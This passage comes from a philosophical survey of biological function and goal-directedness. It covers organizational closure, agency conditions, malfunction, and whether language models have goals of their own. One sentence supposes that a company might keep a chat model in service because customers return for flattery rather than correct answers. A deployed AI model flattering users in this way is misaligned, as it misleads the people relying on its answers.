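| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bich's revised account excludes the flame and the whirlpool, because a system with only one constraint cannot have a second that controls the first. Ecosystems remain an open case. Some philosophers think they have closure, but nobody has yet shown whether they could also have regulatory control.

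The revision restores much of what the feedback theory had right. A kinase that responds to the state of the cell does roughly what a thermostat does in a house. But the cell made the kinase and would eventually fall apart without such controls, whereas a house can stand for years with a broken thermostat. The cell pursues its target through feedback, and the target belongs to the cell because of this closure.

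### Why staying alive is not enough

Some supporters of closure did not believe that organisms have purposes. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes, and that marks itself off from its surroundings. Maturana and Varela thought that purpose belonged to an observer's description of an organism and played no part in how the organism works, so they concluded that living systems have no purposes. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that self-producing organisms have purposes in something like Kant's sense.

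In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo accepted that organisms have purposes but argued that self-production alone could not account for them. Suppose one bacterium is swimming towards sugar and another is drifting away from it. Both are producing themselves, so they do not differ in self-production until the second one dies. Because self-production is all or nothing, it cannot make one living state better than another, and a bacterium that only produced itself would have no reason to prefer the sugar.

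Di Paolo's solution was adaptivity, a system's ability to detect, at least in some circumstances, that it is heading towards the limits within which it can survive, and to change course before it reaches them. These limits are close to those Ashby set for his essential variables, but Ashby's homeostat changed its wiring only after a variable had crossed its limit, whereas an adaptive organism responds to the direction of change. Hunger, for example, can lead an animal to look for food long before it is in danger of starving. With adaptivity, things can go better or worse for a living system, and the difference affects what the system does.

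### Three conditions for agency

Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built these ideas into a definition of agency in 2009. They required three things of an agent:

- Individuality: the system defines itself as a unit distinct from its surroundings, and does not depend on an observer to draw the boundary.
- Asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and is not merely pushed about by them.
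- Normativity: the system regulates this interaction according to norms, which it can meet or fail to meet.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the water, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. The bacterium uses its own energy to turn its flagella, the whip-like filaments that drive it through the water. It also changes how it swims depending on whether the sugar around it is increasing, which helps keep its metabolism going.

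A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. A bacterium carried along by a current is still an individual, but it is not the source of its movement. If its flagella turned at random regardless of its surroundings, it would be the source of its movement but would not be regulating it. A homing torpedo drives itself and corrects its course, so it largely meets the asymmetry condition and has at least a derived norm. It does not meet the individuality condition, because a factory made its casing and its steering does nothing to keep the casing intact. Language models seem likely to fail the same condition.

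The organizational definition does not require nerves, a mind or any representation of the goal, so it can attribute a goal to a bacterium without settling whether anything inside it represents sugar. Okasha's proposal would require an inner state that does. The organizational definition also avoids the difficulty about the cat at the empty mousehole, at least in simple cases. A bacterium can search for sugar in water that contains none, because its own need for food makes sugar its goal.

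### How habits give rise to particular goals

The need to stay alive explains why a wolf hunts, but hardly why someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to derive such goals from a second kind of self-maintenance, that of habits. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels water and gets deeper as the water flows. Acting on a habit strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that make the habit likely to recur. It may also change the surroundings in a way that makes the habit easier to repeat, as when a tea drinker keeps the kettle within reach.

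Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. An agent with its own identity exists only when many habits depend on one another, so that what happens to one can strengthen or endanger the rest. The most general goal of this network of habits is to maintain itself, just as the most general goal of a cell is to stay alive. Each more specific goal is a means to a more general one. To have the drink, the guest needs both the ginger ale and the glass. The guest could get the ginger ale from the refrigerator, a shop or a café, so if the refrigerator is empty, the guest can try the shop without giving up the larger goal.

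Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a temporary attractor, a state that a system tends towards from many starting points but that stops attracting it once reached. They also hold that what happens along the way matters as much as the end state. Without these conditions, every state in which a system ended up would count as its goal, so nothing could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

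They look at three stages of behaviour. At the start, the goal has to begin shaping what the agent does. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or find another route, which covers much of what earlier philosophers meant by persistence and plasticity. At the end, success or failure must affect what the agent does next. If it succeeds, it moves on to something else, and if it fails, it may adjust its method, try a different one or give up in favour of another goal. Repeating the same action regardless of the result, as the coding agent that kept rerunning its tests did, counts against its having the goal. A robot that stops when its sequence of instructions runs out has not shown that reaching the goal made any difference to it.

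Their main example is an error that infants of about 8 to 12 months make, first described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant often searches at A again. More trials at A make the error stronger. Infants who sit for the earlier trials but stand up to search at B do better, which suggests that the habit depends partly on body position.

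Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching towards A and the goal of getting the toy. They can call it an error because the infant's other behaviour shows that the toy is the goal. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the people around them, and they usually correct themselves after several trials. Experimenters have told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants go straight to B when they find nothing at A.

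This is good evidence that the infants want the toy, but it would be equally good evidence if goals had nothing to do with self-maintenance. Scheffler's dog at the cave door needed the same sort of test. Self-maintenance is supposed to add a reason why the toy is the infant's own goal, but this part of the theory is still only a sketch. Barandiaran and Rama do not show how finding one toy helps maintain an infant's web of habits, or what would happen to the web if the infant never found the toy.

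Maintaining a habit can also conflict with maintaining the body. Each cigarette strengthens a smoker's habit but damages the lungs. If both kinds of self-maintenance create norms, a smoker who lights up succeeds by one standard and fails by the other. This may describe smoking accurately, but it means that self-maintenance does not always identify a single goal. Barandiaran and Rama leave the relation between biological norms and those of habit for later work.

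### How an organ can malfunction

A diseased heart that cannot pump seems to fail C1, so by the definition it would have no function. Mossio and colleagues avoid this result by defining functions for types of trait in a class of systems. A heart that does not pump can still belong to a type whose function is pumping. It is dysfunctional because it meets C2 and C3 but fails C1.

Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later added a more specific account of malfunction, based on regulation. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, discusses their example of a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle with blood. When a person has to run from danger, the nervous system switches the body from rest to stress, and the heart pumps faster. If the artery cannot widen enough, it malfunctions because it does not respond as regulation requires, even if it was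 adequate at rest.

Barandiaran objects that this definition leaves out ordinary malfunctions. An artery so narrow that it harms a resting patient would not count as malfunctioning, because there is no change of state. A nervous system that fails to signal a problem would not count either, unless some higher mechanism was supposed to regulate it. He thinks the mistake was to treat functions as all or nothing and then look elsewhere for a way to account for degrees.

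He bases the degrees on how fast an organism needs to change to survive. His model is a simple cell with an amount *A* of internal chemicals and a food supply *F*. If *F* is 2, the cell will eventually die even if it starts with a large reserve, such as an *A* of 10. If *F* is 7, a cell with a high *A* settles at a steady level and one with a fairly low *A* recovers, but one with a very low *A* still dies. This divides the cell's possible states into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food supply stays the same. In the precarious region, it will die unless the supply increases. In the terminal region, it is still alive, but no increase can save it.

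For every state in the precarious region, there is a smallest steady increase in the food supply that would prevent death. The closer a cell is to starvation, the faster it has to increase its intake. Barandiaran calls the set of these minimum increases the normative field. The same approach applies to other needs, such as keeping warm. When a body is too cold, the mechanism that controls its temperature can succeed or fail in several ways.

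| What the mechanism does | Barandiaran's description |
|---|---|
| Warms the body fast enough | Functional |
| Warms it, but too slowly | Subfunctional |
| Cools it further, or acts at random | Malfunctional |
| Does nothing | Nonfunctional |

Allowing for such degrees is an advantage over the standard historical account. Christensen and Bickhard note that if a part is dysfunctional whenever it cannot do what selection favoured, mild short-sightedness and total heart failure are equally dysfunctional. On an organizational account, heart failure is worse because it threatens the whole animal, and the seriousness of short-sightedness can vary. A short-sighted monkey might find less fruit and misread its companions, or it might manage well by relying on its hearing and on other monkeys to notice predators.

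Compensation is a problem for this theory, however. If one kidney fails and the other does the work of both, the blood stays clean, as the body needs. Barandiaran replies that the damaged kidney still counts as dysfunctional because its failure strains the healthy one. Over the years, the extra work can scar the healthy kidney's filters and eventually endanger the patient. This reply depends on that strain. If a spare organ could take over indefinitely without it, the theory would have less reason to call the damaged one defective.

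It can also be hard to say which part is at fault. A starving cell might have a membrane that lets in too little food, or it might be swimming too slowly to find any. Barandiaran suggests varying the performance of each part, within the range physically possible for it, to see which change would meet the cell's needs. If the part is blocked or damaged, we look next at whatever is limiting it. The result depends on how wide a range we allow. If the range covers only what a diseased heart can do in its present condition, a heart working at its feeble maximum meets the standard. If it covers what a healthy heart could do, we first need to define a healthy heart. Barandiaran's best option is to look at the rest of the body, because the size of the blood vessels and the needs of the other organs indicate how much blood the heart would have to pump. He concedes that mapping all these needs for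 a real organism may never be feasible, so for now the full method works only in simplified models.

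## Does self-maintenance attribute too much, and does it avoid history?

Boorse's leaking hose challenges organizational accounts as well as Wright's, since the leak helps itself to persist. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that organizational theorists have not found a good way to exclude such cases. On what he calls "persistence-plus" theories, a trait has a function if it helps itself to persist, or helps its kind to multiply, and also meets some further condition. Garson examines three candidates for this condition and rejects them all.

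### Complexity, differentiation and value

Gerhard Schlosser proposed in 1998 that the system must be complex, meaning that it can produce a state again by different routes in different circumstances. This is close to plasticity. Garson's example is the mimic octopus, which can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake. The neural mechanism behind the mimicry has several ways of keeping the octopus alive and thereby preserving itself, whereas a leaking hose can only give off gas.

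Garson's counterexample is panic disorder. According to a theory the therapist David Clark developed in the 1980s, a panic attack begins when someone misreads a bodily sensation, for example by taking light-headedness in a yoga posture for the start of a heart attack. The person becomes frightened and watches for further sensations, and the fear builds into an attack. One attack makes others more likely in at least two ways. It leaves the person more watchful, so harmless sensations cause alarm more often, and it leads the person to avoid the posture and so never learn that it is safe. Panic disorder is therefore complex in Schlosser's sense, but it seems wrong to say that panic attacks are for making people watchful. Psychologists almost universally describe the disorder as involving dysfunction.

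Mossio and colleagues' requirement of organizational differentiation, that a system's parts play different roles in maintaining it, excludes the candle flame. But Garson argues that panic disorder meets this requirement. Watchfulness leads people to misread sensations, false beliefs lead to avoidance, and the attacks strengthen both the watchfulness and the beliefs.

In 2001, Peter McLaughlin added the condition that a trait's effect must benefit the system, and nothing benefits a hose. He was responding to Bedau's example of clay crystals, which can replicate and compete much as organisms do, although nothing is good or bad for them. Garson objects that McLaughlin never analyses in depth what it means for a system to have a good, and suspects that a careful analysis would go beyond what a naturalistic theory can include.

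In a passage quoted in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011), McLaughlin equates what is good for an organism with what is good for its characteristic activity, which is reproducing itself. He adds that even a non-living system could have a good if it reproduced itself. This makes the idea of a good less mysterious, but it weakens the value condition. If helping a system to reproduce itself is enough to benefit it, then panic attacks benefit the panic disorder, and the condition does not exclude them.

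### Is panic disorder a self-maintaining system?

An organizational theorist could reply that only contributions to the whole organism count, and that panic attacks rarely help anyone survive. Garson thinks this reply would defeat the purpose of the theory, which is supposed to describe self-maintaining systems in general. Saborido and colleagues, for instance, are willing to consider functions in ecosystems.

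A better reply distinguishes closure from a mere cycle, without mentioning organisms. Mossio and Moreno described a frictionless billiard table on which the balls keep each other moving forever. The motion sustains itself but does not make or repair any balls, so they called it a mere cycle and denied that it has closure. Panic disorder looks similar. The attacks strengthen certain connections between nerve cells, but the rest of the body builds those cells and keeps them alive.

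This reply must not exclude cases like the liver cell, which organizational theorists say has closure even though it also depends on the rest of the body for food and oxygen. A liver cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, while the panic loop makes none of the cells it runs on, and that seems a good enough reason to treat them differently.

Barandiaran and Rama cannot give this reply, because they base goals on habits that maintain one another, and habits do not make nerve cells either. Panic disorder is a small web of habits that strengthen one another, so it is hard to see why, on their account, it lacks goals of its own. They could call it a parasite on the person's larger web of habits, as they do with single habits, but they would then have to explain why the larger web sets the standard.

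Garson thinks that harmful things can have functions. He accepts that parts of tumours do, because cancer cells undergo selection inside the body, and the cells that best resist treatment survive and multiply. Saborido and colleagues' account denies functions to cancerous traits, which they count in its favour. Garson adds that if panic disorder adapted to resist new therapies, he would be inclined to say that its parts had functions too. This example may not be neutral, since the evidence that would change his mind looks very much like evidence of selection.

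He has an answer to anyone who distrusts arguments from examples. Organizational theorists also rely on such examples when they add conditions to exclude hoses and flames, and panic disorder, unlike Millikan's accidental double, is a real condition that psychologists study.

Theories based on selection can also attribute too much. On Garson's own theory, outlasting competitors can be enough for a trait to have a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, as critics cited in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* point out, but resisting erosion does not seem to be what their hardness is for. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires the competitors to form a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Like the extra conditions he criticises, this one serves to exclude unwanted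 cases.

### Closure as a theoretical model

A more radical reply is that closure was never a definition, so counterexamples cannot refute it. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, who formalized closure of constraints in 2015, presented it as general and schematic, and said that no real organism would match it in detail. On this view, closure resembles Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, which nobody can build but which helps engineers understand what limits the efficiency of real engines. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot be fully general, realistic and precise at once. If closure sacrifices precision for generality, it will fit some odd cases, and the proper test is whether it helps biologists do research.

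There is some evidence that the idea of self-maintenance is useful in biological research. Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and colleagues used it to model how breast cells form tissue in a gel of fibres. The cells rearrange the fibres, which then affect how other cells move and grow. The researchers could study what each constraint contributed by adding or removing it. The objection about panic disorder doesn't affect whether this was a good way to study breast tissue.

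But a model can be useful without settling what has a function, just as astronomers can predict orbits by treating planets as points even though planets have a size. Mossio and colleagues claimed more than usefulness. They wrote that a trait has a function "if and only if" it meets their three conditions, and that closure explains why a heart is supposed to pump, so panic disorder is a fair test of their claims. The reply also leaves open how closely a system has to fit the idealised model, so it provides no criterion for deciding whether a particular system has goals of its own.

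### Traits that serve the next generation

Self-maintenance also seems to leave out some things that plainly have functions. A father's body produces semen, which meets Mossio and colleagues' condition C2, but the semen does not help to maintain that body, as C1 requires. The semen does help to bring the offspring into existence, but the offspring did not produce it, so neither animal meets both conditions. The problem extends to behaviour. Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, mention the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon. These calls protect the young but do nothing for the parent.

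Chen (2024), in *Two dimensions of the biological function debate*, asks why organizational theorists did not simply deny that sperm has a function. Biologists say it does, but a philosopher can recommend a different usage. A similar denial would seriously weaken a theory of goals, because courtship, nest-building and much migration serve reproduction. Chen cites the philosopher Robert Cummins's example of certain salmon in which the working of the sex organs kills the fish. If an organism's most general goal is to maintain its own conditions of existence, a salmon swimming upstream to spawn and die is not pursuing that goal.

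DeLancey (2006), in *Ontology and teleofunctions*, accepted such functions and split the definition in two. Both halves concern a structure, such as a heart, and three successive times:

- In a self-sustaining function, the structure is needed at the first time to produce an effect at the second, and the effect is needed for the same structure still to exist at the third. All this happens within a single complex system.
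- In a self-reproducing function, the effect is needed for a different structure of the same type to exist at the third time. That structure may be in the same system or in another system of the same type.

Dividing functions into self-sustaining ones, like the heart's, and self-reproducing ones, like semen's, removes the loop that was supposed to explain functions. A heart helps to keep itself in existence, but a batch of semen only helps to produce another batch, and the definition does not explain why this should give the semen a purpose.

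### A self-maintaining system longer than a life

Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard tried to keep a single definition by treating lineages and species as self-maintaining systems. DeLancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, so it is hard to see how its own organization could give it an identity. Saborido and colleagues agreed and looked for a smaller system.

Saborido and colleagues begin with a single animal. Closure always takes time. A person can go only briefly without breathing but can go days without food, so the loop that includes the lungs is much quicker than the one that includes the stomach. While these loops run, the body replaces its materials and changes its shape. If every change produced a new system, nothing would ever maintain itself. They hold that a body remains one self-maintaining organization because each stage passes its organization on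 to the next through a continuous material connection.

They then argue that reproduction meets the same standard. A parent passes its organization to its offspring, and part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring. Parent and offspring therefore form one "encompassing" system. This system produces semen, and semen helps maintain it. It differs from a single animal only in the scale at which an observer views it.

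They support this by pointing out that a self-producing chemical system will disappear if it replaces its parts more slowly than they decay, and will grow and eventually divide if it replaces them faster. It could stay the same size only if the two rates matched exactly. So at the origin of life, reproducing was probably the usual way for such a system to maintain itself.

The weak point is the standard for what counts as one system. If a continuous transfer of matter and organization is enough to unite a mother with her daughter, it also unites the mother with her own mother, and the daughter with her sisters and cousins. By the same reasoning, the system includes every organism that shares an ancestor with them, and perhaps all life on Earth. Saborido and colleagues let an observer's question determine how large a system to consider. That is a sensible way to choose what to study, but the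 system's goals were supposed to belong to it regardless of who was observing it.

### Is the organizational account historical after all?

Artiga and Martínez argue that appealing to the encompassing system turns the organizational account into a version of the etiological theory it was meant to replace. Suppose a particular donkey's semen has not yet fertilised anything. That semen did not help to produce itself. Semen from the donkey's father and earlier ancestors helped to produce it. If it has a function because semen helps to maintain the system that produces semen, then it has that function because earlier semen helped earlier donkeys to reproduce, which is what an etiological theory would say.

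They draw three consequences:

- Whether this semen ever fertilises an egg makes no difference to its function, so the organizational account is open to the same complaint of idleness that its supporters make against selected effects.
- If the semen must help to maintain itself, then all the semen in the donkey's lineage has to count as one and the same item, scattered over many generations. A donkey would share its semen with its father but not its heart, which Artiga and Martínez call outlandish.
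- Hearts help to maintain the lineage as well. Unless there is a reason to treat hearts and semen differently, the function of a heart will also depend on what ancestral hearts did.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that closure has no direction in time. They accept that their account is etiological in Wright's sense but deny that it has to appeal to the past. In a real animal, the heart helps to maintain the lungs, which then help to maintain the heart, in a chain of events that never returns to its starting point. A biologist gets a circle only by treating the later heart as the same heart and ignoring when each event happens. In the resulting diagram, the heart depends on the lungs and the lungs on the heart, and to have a function is to have a place in such a diagram. Mossio and Saborido say that the same holds across generations, and that for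 this purpose it is irrelevant that the diagram covers several animals, some of which are parents of others.

A description can leave out dates, as "The neighbours feed each other's cats" does. But that sentence is true only because of what each neighbour does on particular days, and one can still ask whether those days must be in the past. Mossio and Saborido answer that the effects that explain why a trait is there may be past, present or future, and that the explanation may even concern what would happen. Their account therefore doesn't require earlier generations, and a trait could have a function that it performs only once in the history of life.

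The reply is less successful against the complaint of idleness. Most semen never fertilises an egg, so if it has a function, it must have it because it occupies the same place in the diagram as semen that does fertilise one. Its own effects then do not settle whether it has that function. The same is true of any theory on which a heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, and Artiga and Martínez do not regard this as a serious fault. They argue that the organizational account has no advantage here, and for semen they seem to be right.

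Their argument about hearts is easier to resist. An organizational theorist could adopt the rule that a trait's function depends on the smallest self-maintaining system in which its effects help maintain it, or others like it. For a heart, this system is the animal's own body. For semen, the loop is not complete until there are offspring that can produce semen. The theorist would then have a reason to treat the two differently, and could attribute functions to hearts without referring to ancestors. But the rule would make it even more important to deny that panic disorder has closure, because the panic loop is smaller than the person who has it.

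### Cells that kill themselves

Cell suicide, or apoptosis, is a harder test, because here a part of the organism works by destroying itself. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, concentrates on the enzyme caspase-3. In a healthy cell, one protein restrains another that can cut up DNA. When the cell receives a signal to die, caspase-3 cuts the first protein, which frees the second. The cell shrinks and breaks into neat fragments, which other cells consume. About 10 billion cells die this way every day in an adult human. In an embryo, apoptosis removes the cells between the developing fingers. Later in life, it removes infected cells and cells with damaged DNA, which might otherwise form tumours.

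Caspase-3 clearly does not help to maintain the cell, so its function would have to come from the body. Holt finds three problems with this:

- Montévil and Mossio hold that a single cell has too little influence on the body to count as one of its constraints, and only large groups of cells do. The caspase-3 in any one cell would then have no function.
- Caspase-3 does not maintain itself by way of the body, because it perishes with the cell.
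- If the function of caspase-3 comes from the body, it is unclear why the function of the cell's membrane should come from the cell, given that the membrane helps to maintain the body too.

The rule about the smallest loop would solve the problem of the membrane, which supports itself by keeping its own cell alive. Caspase-3 supports other caspase-3 only through the body. Holt's other two problems become less serious if the trait is the body's whole stock of caspase-3. The body makes this stock, and because some of it destroys dangerous cells, the body survives to make more. Holt denies that even a population of caspase-3 maintains itself, but only a small part of the stock perishes on any day, and that loss helps the rest last longer. This view implies that a particular molecule owes its function to what others like it do, which Mossio and Saborido already accept for semen. Holt prefers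 DeLancey's split, on which caspase-3 has a self-reproducing function, and accepts that no loop then explains the function.

Some single-celled algae also undergo apoptosis, though they have no larger body to save. Holt reports experiments in which a dying alga helped neighbours of the same species but could harm those of a different strain. The usual explanation is kin selection: algae that die this way have fewer offspring, but their relatives, which carry many of the same genes, have more. A selected-effects account can easily give these deaths a function. The system of parent and offspring does not cover these deaths, because the algae that benefit need not descend from the one that dies. An organizational theorist would have to include all the surviving relatives in one self-maintaining system, and would again have to say where such a system ends.

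### Three senses of "historical"

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "historical" can mean at least three things. First, a theory may require a system to have some kind of past before it can have functions or goals. Garson illustrates this dependence by noting that two people are siblings because of where they came from, whereas a lump of metal is iron because of its atoms, even if it came into existence a moment ago. Second, a theory may make the stronger requirement that the past involved selection, in which some variants lasted or multiplied at the expense of others. Third, a theory may explain why something exists now by the effects that it, or earlier things like it, had. Artiga and Martínez use "etiological" in this third sense and explicitly say that it does not require selection.

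| Account | Needs a past at all? | Needs a selective past? | Explains present existence by earlier effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McLaughlin's organizational account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schlosser's organizational account | No | No | No, it looks to future existence |
| Closure abstracted from time | No | No | It can, but need not |
| Mayr's teleonomy | Only enough for the program to exist before the behaviour | No | No |
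| Negative feedback | No | No | No |

Wright's definition most naturally explains why something exists now by its earlier effects, though Mossio and Saborido read it more broadly. It does not require selection. DeLancey's definitions relate three successive times without saying which is the present, so they do not commit him to a past. If Artiga and Martínez are right about semen, closure across generations belongs with McLaughlin's account. Even then, such closure would not amount to a selected-effects theory, because a lineage of donkeys could maintain itself through semen without competing with a rival.

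Closure may still have arisen through selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) classes organizational theories as "indirect" natural-selection accounts, in which selection produces self-maintaining organisms but is not part of the definition of a function.

Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that the leading "ahistorical" theories all refer to history somewhere, for example when they appeal to a species' natural habitat. The self-maintenance account may also need history to explain malfunction. Mossio and colleagues say that a heart that cannot pump still belongs to a type whose function is pumping. If hearts belong to that type by descent, the account depends on ancestors. It can avoid this by grouping hearts by their structure and by how a body builds and maintains them. That might still involve the history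 of one body, but not a history of selection.

The accounts give different verdicts on Millikan's accidental double. On a selected-effects account, the double's heart has no function at first, however well it pumps. On McLaughlin's account, it acquires one within about a minute, once the blood it pumps has helped keep it alive. On Schlosser's, it has one immediately. More strangely, McLaughlin's account gives no function to a male double's semen, because no earlier semen helped to produce it, but would give one to the semen of any son he fathered.

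## Can a system that does not maintain itself have goals?

If goals depend on self-maintenance, a chess network has none of its own, however well it plays. People make the chips it runs on, pay for the electricity and replace whatever breaks, and winning a game does nothing to keep the network in existence. One response is to accept this conclusion. Another is that the network has derived goals, which it owes to the people who make and use it. A third is that only interests depend on self-maintenance, not goals, where a system has interests if things can go well or badly for it.

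### The case against goals in language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They apply the three conditions for agency described earlier: individuality, asymmetry and normativity.

A language model fails the individuality condition because its activity, unlike a bacterium's, does not produce the system itself. Answering a question does not even change the model's weights. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing, but none of these separates itself from its surroundings.

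Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model fails the normativity condition because it has nothing at risk. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer carries on as before. Training imposes a standard through a "loss function", which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, but people choose that function and the finished model runs without it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked, but do not do so unprompted.

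Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about whether a model meets the asymmetry condition. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and then passively produces one piece of text after another. But it also takes its own text back in, and developers can give it stored notes, tools and instructions to plan ahead. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes and photographs. A model that writes a plan and then follows it has partly determined its own later output. They still do not consider it an agent, because it fails the other two conditions.

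They accept that a model's output can have the structure of purposeful activity. A model asked for a wedding plan will put booking the hall before sending the invitations, because it learned from text by people who had purposes. They say that machines reach "end states" and human individuals have "purposes", and they use "goal" as a neutral word for both. They therefore conclude that models have no purposes of their own, though people could still talk about a model's goals in a weaker sense.

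Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues more generally that organisms and machines both work towards ends, but a machine's end is useful to somebody else, while an organism acts on its own behalf. An organism's parts produce and repair one another, whereas a machine needs someone outside it to decide which parts to replace, and to replace them. Nicholson concludes that a whole machine can have a function but a whole organism cannot, because an organism isn't *for* anything. In an example he quotes from McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner helps the machine to work, which is good for its owner. People can still give an organism a function by using it. A dairy cow, for instance, has ends of its own and also serves the farmer's.

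### Which premises depend on performance?

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's premises concern what a language model is, and others concern how well it performs. Models do not make their own weights or hardware, and no improvement in skill would change that. But the two philosophers also report that models plan badly and score far below people on tests of agents. They warn that small errors build up when nobody corrects them, so an agent that is 98 per cent accurate at making a cake may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. The arithmetic supports this warning, since an agent that has a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake will complete a 50-step task only 36 per cent of the time. Barandiaran and Almendros call it an open empirical question whether models can even operate as if they were agents.

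Later results are more encouraging. In 2026 experiments by Lin and colleagues, the coding agent Codex solved about three-quarters of one set of 100 software repair tasks. An agent that can do this can operate as if it had a goal, at least in programming. The claim that models detect mistakes only when prompted also needs qualifying, since a coding agent can run its own tests and revise its work when they fail.

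The structural premises still hold after these improvements. A coding agent that can correct its mistakes is still in no danger if it doesn't correct them. But developers can change structure too, as they did with the OpenLife agents, which must stay within a budget to keep running. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept Nicholson's contrast between the internal ends of organisms and the external ends of ordinary artifacts, but they treat it as one consideration among several and do not think it can separate every organism from every possible machine.

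The structural premises show that a language model fails a definition of agency based on self-maintenance, but they may not be about goals at all. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models could comfortably count as agents on a different theory, which explains the mind by inferences from internal representations of the world. Their argument therefore depends on a prior choice of theory. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a system can be goal-directed without being an agent, but they still define goal-directedness by reference to keeping a system viable. The facts about chips and weights provide no independent argument for that link between goals and viability.

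### How artifacts acquire purposes from their users

An organizational theorist can allow that an artifact has a purpose if it helps to maintain something that maintains itself. Nahas considers how this would work for a beaver's dam. The beavers build and repair the dam, and the dam shelters the beavers, so it resembles an organ outside the body. The dam exists partly because of what it does, but only through its effect on the beavers.

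*Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function* (Artiga, 2011) describes how supporters of the organizational account hoped to extend it to technology in general. In their view, organisms, cultural practices and artifacts all persist because some feedback process restores them. Organisms and practices repair themselves, whereas artifacts rely on people for repair. In each case, the parts can have functions because they help to sustain the whole and a process of renewal sustains them.

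Artiga doubts that the account works even for organisms. One of his objections is that a body does not maintain its ears because of what they do, since it would go on maintaining them if the person became deaf. This objection is weaker for artifacts. A company that runs a chat model will probably shut it down if people stop using it, so the model's maintenance does depend on its effects. But it depends on whatever effect brings in money. If customers come back for flattery and not for correct answers, flattery keeps the model in service, and the extended account would make flattery its function.

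Nahas raises a different problem, about objects that nobody maintains. A person may pick up a rock and use it to hammer in a stake. The rock then has a function, but hammering wears it down instead of helping it last. A knife also continues to exist after it stops cutting. One could reply that a society keeps making knives because they cut, but this explains why the type exists, not the individual knife, and it doesn't help with the rock. Nahas therefore starts from the goal of the person using the object. On this view, a screwdriver is for driving screws relative to the manufacturer's goal, and for opening a tin of paint relative to the goal of someone who uses it that way.

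### The goal-contribution account and its critics

Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini developed a similar idea into a general theory in 2017. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini explain that this "goal-contribution" account defines a function as a regular contribution to an organism's goals. The basic biological goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring regularity excludes lucky effects. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, saving people from bombs does not become a function of headaches. A trait malfunctions if it fails to make its contribution at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation.

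The account does not require a history of selection, which Dong and Piccinini think is an advantage for new mutations and newly invented gadgets. In 2024, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi defended selected effects against this point in *Selection is Inescapable*, arguing that new artifacts usually do have a selective history of the right kind. Designers select parts for what they will do, and users select tools. Alternatively, an artifact can inherit its function from the designer's intention, which has its own selective history. Hundertmark and colleagues accept that a biological trait that appeared all at once would have no function, only an accidental benefit.

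Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, replied that inventors sometimes make useful things by accident, and that how such a thing came about is irrelevant if it regularly serves its users' goals. They also cited a bacterium that acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium. The gene protects the recipient at once, although selection did not put it there. Hundertmark answered that the gene may bring a history of selection with it. A similar question arises when a company uses a network trained for one task to do another.

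Dong and Piccinini had been vague about how regular a contribution must be. They now suggested that it should be regular enough for natural selection to act on it. Hundertmark replied that their account then could not avoid selection. This is true in a sense, but the account remains ahistorical because it requires only that selection could act on the contribution, not that it has done so.

Hundertmark's other, more serious objection concerns whether any member of a type actually has to perform the function. If none has to, a womb might have the function of releasing eggs merely because doing so would be useful. But if some must, a disease that stopped every lung from working would deprive lungs of their function. Dong and Piccinini had said that lungs would keep their function in an epidemic because, if they contributed to survival, they would do so by supplying oxygen. That distinguishes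 lungs from wombs only if something about lungs connects them with supplying oxygen even when they are not doing it. Their structure might provide the connection, but Dong and Piccinini would have to explain how.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a proposal for a 2026 philosophy conference, applies the idea of borrowed purposes directly to AI. Some philosophers use functions to explain what the states inside a network represent, and they usually derive those functions from training. The proposal derives them from people's intentions instead. It defines two kinds of "deployment function":

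- A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

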